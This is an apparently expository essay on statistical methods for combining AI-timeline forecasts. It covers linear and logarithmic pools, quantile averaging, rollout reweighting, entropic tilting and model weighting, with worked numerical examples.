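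If each forecast already has the right spread, a linear pool of them is underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that this underconfidence is proportional to how much the forecasts disagree on average. But people's forecasts are often too narrow, and then the extra width helps. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) suggests this as one reason linear pooling works well in practice. Timeline forecasters may have the same problem, since respondents to Epoch AI's survey about 2025 gave revenue forecasts that were too narrow.

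Statisticians can correct the pooled forecast's width by narrowing each forecast around its own median before pooling. In the example, reducing both log standard deviations from 0.8 to 0.69 would bring the pooled forecast's log standard deviation back to 0.8. To know whether 0.69 is right, though, a forecaster would need a record of how often similar past forecasts were too narrow or too wide.

The linear pool behaves worst when the forecasts barely overlap. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3, whose pool has two peaks. The median can then fall between the peaks, where neither forecast puts much probability, and small changes in the weights can move it a long way.

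Suppose a model's median is 2 years and a judgment's is 20, both with a log standard deviation of 0.3. The pool's median is 3 years with 55% of the weight on the model, but over 13 years with 45%. Reporting only the median would hide that the forecast combines a fast scenario and a slow one.

### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasts together instead of adding them:

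f(t) ∝ f_M(t)^w × f_J(t)^(1−w).

Here f(t) is the probability density, or how likely the milestone is to arrive around time t, and ∝ means the forecaster rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights, the example pair gives another lognormal distribution, with a median of 6 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The 90% date is about 16.7 years away, more than two years earlier than with the linear pool.

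For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who puts the chance of an event at 0.1% and another who puts it at 50%. The linear pool gives about 25%, but the logarithmic pool gives only about 3%, because the first expert's near-certainty has more influence on the result.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows when logarithmic pooling is sensible, using the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. In effect, one expert has almost ruled out the first bed, the other has almost ruled out the second, and neither has other information. Together they have good evidence that the monster is under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives that bed 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it just under 50%.

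In a logarithmic pool, an overconfident forecast near zero can pull the combined probability close to zero. If none of a model's 1,000 rollouts reaches the milestone in 2027, the pool gives 2027 no chance at all, whatever probability the forecaster's judgment assigns and however little weight the model gets. This is a real danger for timeline models. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI that the group concluded three months later had already happened. If a forecaster's own judgment had been 50%, pooling it equally with 4% would have given 27% by the linear method and 17% by the logarithmic one.

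Even when it works as intended, the logarithmic pool averages the evidence behind the forecasts instead of adding it up. If the model and the judgment rested on entirely separate evidence, the combined forecast should be narrower than either. *Forecast combinations* describes a method by Winkler that allows for this. For two forecasts that have the same log standard deviation σ, and whose errors have correlation ρ, the combined log standard deviation is

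σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2).

With ρ = 0, the example pair gives 0.57 and a 90% date 12.4 years away. With ρ = 0.8, it gives 0.76 and 15.9 years. With ρ = 1, the result matches the logarithmic pool's. A forecaster who built the model and supplied the judgment should assume a high correlation, so the difference between the true ρ and 1 probably doesn't make the logarithmic pool much too wide.

### Averaging quantiles

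A third way is to average dates instead of probabilities. The forecaster takes the date by which each forecast reaches 10%, averages the two dates, and does the same at every other percentage:

Q(p) = w × Q_M(p) + (1 − w) × Q_J(p),

where Q(p) is the number of years by which the probability reaches p. The medians of 4 and 9 years average to 6.5. The 90% dates of 11.2 and 25.1 years average to about 18.1.

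Averaging quantiles keeps the shape of the original forecasts when they share one, so it doesn't create two peaks. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* reports that it gives the same mean as the linear pool with a lower variance, and that it did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. According to *Forecast combinations*, Busetti found in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts* that it did better than both the linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases. But *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* proves that forecasts that each have the right spread can produce an average that doesn't.

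The combined median depends on the units being averaged. If the two medians are 4 and 9 years, averaging the waits gives 6.5 years, averaging their logarithms gives 6, and averaging the speeds (one milestone per 4 years and one per 9) gives about 5.5. None of these choices is neutral, although logarithms are natural for a model built on doublings.

Averaging quantiles also causes a problem for timelines that it doesn't cause for inflation forecasts, because a milestone may never arrive. Suppose the judgment gives a 15% chance of never and the model gives none. The judgment's 90% date is then infinite, so the average is too, and the combined forecast has a 15% chance of never however little weight the judgment gets. The linear pool would give 7.5% with equal weights and 0.15% with 1% of the weight on the judgment, which is far more reasonable. Someone averaging quantiles should therefore combine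 the chances of never separately, then average the dates for the futures in which the milestone arrives.

### Why the late dates differ

The example so far assumes that the model and the judgment are equally uncertain. A judgment often has a wider spread than a model, so the last two columns of this table repeat the calculations with a log standard deviation of 1.2 for the judgment. All figures are in years from now, and the model and the judgment have equal weight.

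| | Median | 90% date | Median, wider judgment | 90% date, wider judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.0 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| Judgment | 9.0 | 25.1 | 9.0 | 41.9 |
| Linear pool | 6.0 | 19.0 | 5.5 | 25.8 |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.0 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 17.2 |
| Averaged quantiles | 6.5 | 18.1 | 6.5 | 26.5 |

With equal spreads, the judgment gives a 10% chance that the milestone takes more than 25 years, and the model gives about 1%. The linear pool averages the two to get 5.5%, so its result is always at least half the judgment's probability, however low the model's is. In the logarithmic pool, a low probability from either forecast lowers the result, which here is 3.7%. Averaging quantiles gives 4.6%.

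Widening the judgment makes the contrast much larger. The judgment's 90% date moves from 25 to 42 years, but the logarithmic pool's moves by only half a year, because the logarithmic pool gives a wide distribution less influence. It places the median by weighting each forecast by 1 ÷ variance, so the judgment has only 31% of the influence despite the nominally equal weights. The combined median moves earlier, to 5.1 years.

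The logarithmic pool gives more influence to the narrower distribution, which is reasonable if the model is narrower because it contains more information. But a timeline model that leaves out wars, data shortages and unknown bottlenecks will be narrow because of those omissions, and giving it more influence for that reason is a serious mistake.

The linear pool suits a forecaster who thinks that either the model or the judgment is roughly right but doesn't know which. The logarithmic pool suits two well-calibrated forecasts that each reflect evidence the other lacks. Averaging quantiles works best when the two distributions have similar shapes and differ mostly in where they are centered. For a model and a wider judgment from the same person, the linear pool is usually the safest default, provided the forecaster checks whether the combined distribution has two peaks.

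### Reweighting rollouts

The pools combine forecasts of a single date, but a timeline model produces whole futures. Each rollout has a date for AC, a date for TED-AI, and a path of computing power and research progress in between. Reweighting the rollouts lets a forecaster change the distribution of one date while leaving the contents of each rollout unchanged.

The forecaster divides the dates into ranges and gives each rollout the weight

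weight = forecaster's probability for the range ÷ model's probability for the range.

Halstead's August 2026 forecast for AC gives these weights, if his model's "nearly 90%" by January 2035 counts as 90%.

| AC arrives | Model | Halstead | Weight of each rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 2 |

The weights also change the forecast for takeoff. Suppose takeoff lasts under a year in 60% of the rollouts with AC before 2030, 40% of those in the middle range and 20% of the late ones. The model's overall chance of such a fast takeoff is

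0.7 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 52%.

After reweighting, it is

0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 48%.

Giving the late rollouts more weight has lowered the chance of a fast takeoff by four percentage points, even though the forecaster has said nothing about takeoff.

That is an improvement only if early AC dates go with fast takeoffs, as they do in the model. Kokotajlo has doubted this link, and a forecaster who shares his doubt should adjust takeoff separately instead of accepting the four points.

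Reweighting also keeps milestones in order. If SAR comes no later than TED-AI in every rollout, then every rollout that has reached TED-AI by a given date has also reached SAR. The probability of SAR by that date is therefore at least as high as the probability of TED-AI under any weights, so SAR's median can't come later.

The method can't create futures that the model never produced. If no rollout has AC after 2050, no weight can give that a 10% chance. If only a few do, the forecast depends heavily on those few. Forecasters can measure this with the effective sample size, which is roughly how many equally weighted rollouts would give results as precise. As a share of the original number it is

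1 ÷ the sum over ranges of (forecaster's probability² ÷ model's probability).

For Halstead's three ranges, the effective sample size is 90% of the actual one, so 1,000 weighted rollouts are about as precise as 900 unweighted ones. If the model had given only 1% to the late range and the forecaster wanted 20%, each late rollout would get a weight of 20. Ten of the 1,000 rollouts would then determine a fifth of the forecast, and the effective sample size would be only about 215.

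### Halstead's takeoff forecast

Halstead combined reweighting with changes to the rollouts themselves. As the AI Futures Project describes it, his procedure for forecasting TED-AI had three parts:

1. For each rollout, he drew a maximum takeoff length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, each equally likely. If the model's takeoff was longer than the maximum, he shortened it to the maximum.
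2. He imposed his six-month minimum takeoff length with a 25% chance in each rollout.
3. He reweighted all the rollouts to match his own distribution for AC.

The maximum lengths stand in for the automation of hardware research and chip production, which the model leaves out. In one example rollout, AC arrives in January 2036 and TED-AI follows 12 years later. If Halstead draws a maximum of five years, TED-AI moves from 2048 to 2041. The rollout also gets about twice the normal weight because its AC date is late. In another, AC arrives in March 2028 and TED-AI two months later. If the minimum applies, TED-AI moves from May to September, and the rollout gets a weight of about 0.86.

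Before reweighting, Halstead's maximum lengths cut the chance of a takeoff longer than ten years to a quarter of the model's figure, because such a takeoff is kept only when he draws no limit. They halve the chance of a takeoff longer than five years, which is kept when he draws either ten years or no limit. Halstead thought that accounting for hardware automation would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". If the model's chance of more than five years was 10%, the limits reduce it to 5%, which fits that description. If it was 40%, they reduce it to 20%, and he would have needed stricter limits to match what he said.

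His procedure is still better than moving the date of TED-AI by hand, because it changes only the rollouts where the omitted factor matters. A more realistic version would make the maximum depend on how much compute and how many robots the rollout has at AC, since those affect how soon AIs can expand chip production.

### Entropic tilting

Reweighting by date ranges is a special case of entropic tilting, which changes a model's distribution as little as possible while making it match a stated judgment. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, set out the general theory. The forecaster states one or more conditions, such as "a 60% chance before 2030", and then looks for the distribution f that meets them while minimising its distance from the model's distribution p:

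D = the average, under f, of ln(f ÷ p).

This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when f equals p and grows as f moves away from it. The solution always has the same form. Each rollout gets a weight proportional to

exp(τ₁s₁ + τ₂s₂ + …),

where each s is a quantity the forecaster has stated a condition about, and a computer finds the values of τ that satisfy the conditions. If the conditions are probabilities for date ranges, each s is 1 for rollouts in its range and 0 for the others, and the formula reduces to the ratio that gave 0.86, 1 and 2.

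If the forecaster's adjusted distribution is correct, D is the average logarithm of the factor by which one observed arrival would raise the odds of that distribution against the model's. For Halstead's three ranges, D is about 0.046, which corresponds to a factor of 1.05. Someone initially undecided between the two forecasts would end up only about 51% confident in the adjusted one. His adjustment is small in this sense, even though it doubles the probability of a late AC.

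The result depends on what the forecaster chooses to state. If a forecaster tilts the example model, which has a median of 4 years, by stating only that the median should be 6, rollouts that take less than six years get a weight of 0.72 and the rest get 1.63. The 90% date moves only from 11.2 to 13.8 years, because the forecaster has said nothing specific about late dates. The new distribution also has an unnatural jump at six years, where the weight rises by a factor of 2.3.

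Constraining the average logarithm of the wait avoids the jump. To move the median to 6 years, each rollout gets a weight proportional to its wait raised to the power 0.63, so an eight-year rollout counts about 1.55 times as much as a four-year one. The new distribution is lognormal with a 90% date of 16.7 years, the same as stretching by 1.5 gave. But stretching makes every rollout slower, while tilting leaves the rollouts unchanged and gives more weight to the slow ones. If the slow rollouts have different takeoffs from the fast ones, only tilting changes the takeoff forecast.

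A condition on the ordinary mean, such as "an average wait of ten years", sometimes has no solution. Tallman and West point out that this happens with some long-tailed distributions, and it happens when moving the example model's mean later. With a finite set of rollouts, a computer may still find an answer, but it will depend on a handful of the latest arrivals. Conditions on probabilities avoid this problem, as long as the model gives every range a nonzero probability.

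Large adjustments also quickly reduce the effective number of rollouts. In one of Tallman and West's examples, raising a distribution's lower quartile, median and upper quartile by 5%, 15% and 20% left an effective sample size of around 70%. Raising them by 15%, 25% and 50% left around 17%. A figure this low is a sign that the model and the judgment conflict, and the forecaster should find out why before trusting the tilted result.

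Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf (2026), in *A robust approach to tilting*, warn that tilting can produce a distribution that is degenerate or has several peaks. They correct the forecast's shape by restricting it to a flexible family of smooth curves. This doesn't help someone who wants to carry the adjustment through to takeoff, because a smooth curve for AC isn't linked to the model's rollouts.

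Tilting differs from conditioning on evidence. The AI Futures Project conditioned on evidence when it kept only the rollouts that matched METR's November estimate of the speed-up, which is something the model simulates. A probability like "60% before 2030" isn't an observation, so no single rollout can match or contradict it. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) makes this distinction and treats imposing an outside view as a decision about which forecast to use, not as an inference from data. Tilting therefore provides no evidence that the outside view is right. If the 60% only reflects the forecaster's bad mood, tilting carries that bias into the forecasts for every later milestone.

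Central banks use tilting to combine economic models with surveys of professional forecasters. Banque de France (2023) describes it as a simple way to correct a useful model that may be wrong in some respects. For the same reason, tilting best suits timelines when the forecaster trusts how the model connects milestones but not the date it gives for the first one.

### Weighting several models

Some forecasters combine several models before they apply any judgment. Since August 2026, each AI Futures Project forecaster has run the group's model three times, anchoring AC once each to time horizon, coding uplift and revenue, and then combined the results in a linear pool using their own weights.

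The group gives coding uplift the most weight, partly because the level that corresponds to AC is clearer for uplift than for time horizon or revenue. Uplift's growth also seems closer to a steady exponential than time horizon's. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog trusted revenue least, because companies can sell pilot projects and finance one another's purchases without their AIs improving. Another quoted the project's website as giving uplift 49.9% of the weight in Kokotajlo's forecast.

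If all three methods gave the same distribution, a linear pool would return that distribution unchanged, so their agreement would not narrow the forecast. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because his three methods agreed, and he had to make that adjustment by hand. According to the reader's figures, the uplift method alone gave a 90% date of May 2031 for AC, while his final 90% date was April 2030.

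Winkler's approach gives a rough idea of how much to narrow a forecast when three methods agree. The combined log standard deviation should be 93% of the original if the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 58% if the errors are unrelated. Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three methods himself, and the methods share most of the model, so a slight narrowing was about right.

In a 2023 review by Epoch AI, eight staff members gave subjective weights to five very different published models of transformative or general AI, based on how likely they thought each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate. On average, they gave 50% of the weight to Cotra's biological anchors and 28% to Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which estimates the chance of success mainly from how long researchers have been trying without success. The weighted linear pool gave a 27% chance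 of such AI by 2050 and a median of 2089.

Epoch's staff weighted the models so differently that they could have reached very different forecasts from the same models. One person gave biological anchors a weight of 83%, and another gave it 14%. Using the review's figures for each model, the first person's weights imply about a 41% chance by 2050 and the second's about 16%. Epoch warned that its results were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of pooling, because some of the models put a lot of probability centuries away. One had a median after the year 3000, which would have greatly shifted an average of dates.

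Epoch used a different method for judgments. It averaged the logarithms of the odds at each date from five forecasts by individuals and groups, and got a median of 2045. For the example pair, this version of logarithmic pooling gives a median of 6 years and a 90% date about 16.3 years away, close to the 16.7 years from pooling densities.

Epoch's reasoning for using two methods was that a model says what follows from its assumptions, so a forecaster should weight it by the chance that they are true:

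P(arrival) = the sum over models of P(assumptions) × P(arrival, given the assumptions).

A person's forecast already allows for various assumptions, so combining people's forecasts means combining what different people know. The distinction between people's forecasts and models is sound, but the formula works only if exactly one model's set of assumptions is true. All five models could be wrong, and giving them weights that add up to 100% leaves no room for that. Adding a sixth option, "none of these", with its own weight and a deliberately wide distribution, would account for this possibility.

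Bayesian model averaging has the same weakness. It updates each model's weight according to how well the model predicted new data. If two equally weighted models gave probabilities of 4% and 12% to an event that then happened, their new weights would be 25% and 75%. With enough data, nearly all the weight goes to one model, even if all of them are wrong. Timeline forecasters have little data, so the more immediate danger is that one surprising result changes the weights too much.

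### Building the missing factor into the model

When a forecaster can describe how an omitted factor works, adding it to the equations is often better than adjusting the output. Suppose a model predicts that AC is 12 doublings of time horizon away and that each doubling takes four months, for a total of 48 months. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that training data will run short after the sixth doubling, which would make each later doubling take 50% longer.

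Suppose a model forecasts 48 months, but the forecaster sees a 30% chance of a shortage that would add 12 months. They might adjust the model's output by multiplying the 12-month delay by 30% and moving every rollout 3.6 months later. The result is 51.6 months, which matches neither the forecast without a shortage (48 months) nor the forecast with one (60 months). If they instead add the shortage to the model's equations, 70% of rollouts take 48 months and 30% take 60. The equations also capture how the delay depends on doubling time, which a uniform shift would miss. The shortage delays a rollout by 12 months if its doubling time is four months, but by 21 months if its doubling time is seven.

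The extended model also makes a prediction that someone can check before AC arrives. It gives about a 30% chance that growth will slow after the sixth doubling; otherwise, growth should stay the same. A general allowance for data shortages would not show when to look for a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project extended its model in this way in August 2026, when it added the time companies need to retrain their AIs. The group had built this part for its policy research, and it also let them estimate the effects of rules that limit computing power, which they could not have done by adjusting a date.

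Extending a model takes much more work than adding a year to its forecast, and every new equation can contain a bug. Most of the new parameters will also be guesses. The example replaces one judgment with three: the 30%, the sixth doubling and the 50%. The extra work is worthwhile if the forecaster has separate reasons for each number, or if the factor interacts with other parts of the model. A forecaster who knows only that data "might be a problem" gains nothing by splitting that concern into three parameters, and may mislead readers who mistake the extra detail for knowledge.

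After the extension, the forecaster has to remove any old adjustment for the same factor.

### Choosing weights without a track record

*Forecast combinations* recommends a simple average when a forecaster has little history from which to estimate better weights, or when the process behind the data may change. Both conditions apply to AI timelines, so equal weights are a sensible start for two forecasts that are really separate.

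Forecasters can then check how much the choice matters. For the example pair, the linear pool gives these results.

| Weight on the model | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.8 years | 15.2 years |
| 50% | 6.0 years | 19.0 years |
| 25% | 7.4 years | 22.3 years |

Changing the weight from 75% to 25% moves the median by 2.6 years, while the choice among the three pooling methods moves it by at most half a year, so the weight matters more here. The pooling method mattered more for Epoch's models, whose late tails differed enormously. A forecaster can check which matters more by trying a few weights with each method.

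Unequal weights need a reason that someone else could assess, such as a tested prediction or a known error in the model. TU Delft's *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles* describes the Classical Model, a method for combining experts' distributions that emphasizes weights based on performance. For timelines, scores on near-term predictions should move the weights only part of the way from equal to performance-based, because those predictions can't test everything that matters for AC.

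It also helps to choose the weight before seeing the model's output. Otherwise a forecaster can pick whatever weight gives the date they already expected, and the pool then only restates their judgment. Asking several people for weights, as Epoch did, makes it harder for any one of them to steer the result, and publishing the individual answers lets readers see how much the result depends on whose weight is used.

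### When not to combine

A model and a judgment should not be pooled if the judgment already takes the model into account, because pooling would count the model twice. Epoch called models "prior-forming" and people's forecasts "posterior-forming" for roughly this reason, and it published separate medians of 2089 and 2045 instead of averaging them. Its comparison includes both Cotra's model and her own forecast, which drew on that model.

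Combining also adds nothing if one forecast contains everything useful in the other. When Lifland and Jurkovic fixed the errors in their 2025 models, they had no reason to average the corrected versions with the faulty ones. But *Forecast combinations* notes that a seemingly redundant forecast can become the better one if conditions change suddenly, so an old model based on different assumptions may be worth keeping.

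When a reliable fact contradicts a model's basic assumptions, the forecaster should build a new model or replace the forecast rather than compromise between the model and their judgment. If a government has banned large training runs until 2032, a model that assumes no ban shouldn't get half the weight in an unconditional forecast.

Pooling the two forecasts is less useful when they call for different actions. Suppose a model gives a median of 2 years and the judgment gives 20. A research group choosing between a quick project and a ten-year one learns little from a pooled median somewhere in between. The probability that each forecast is roughly right is more useful, because the group can then decide how much of its work should produce results in two years and how much in twenty.
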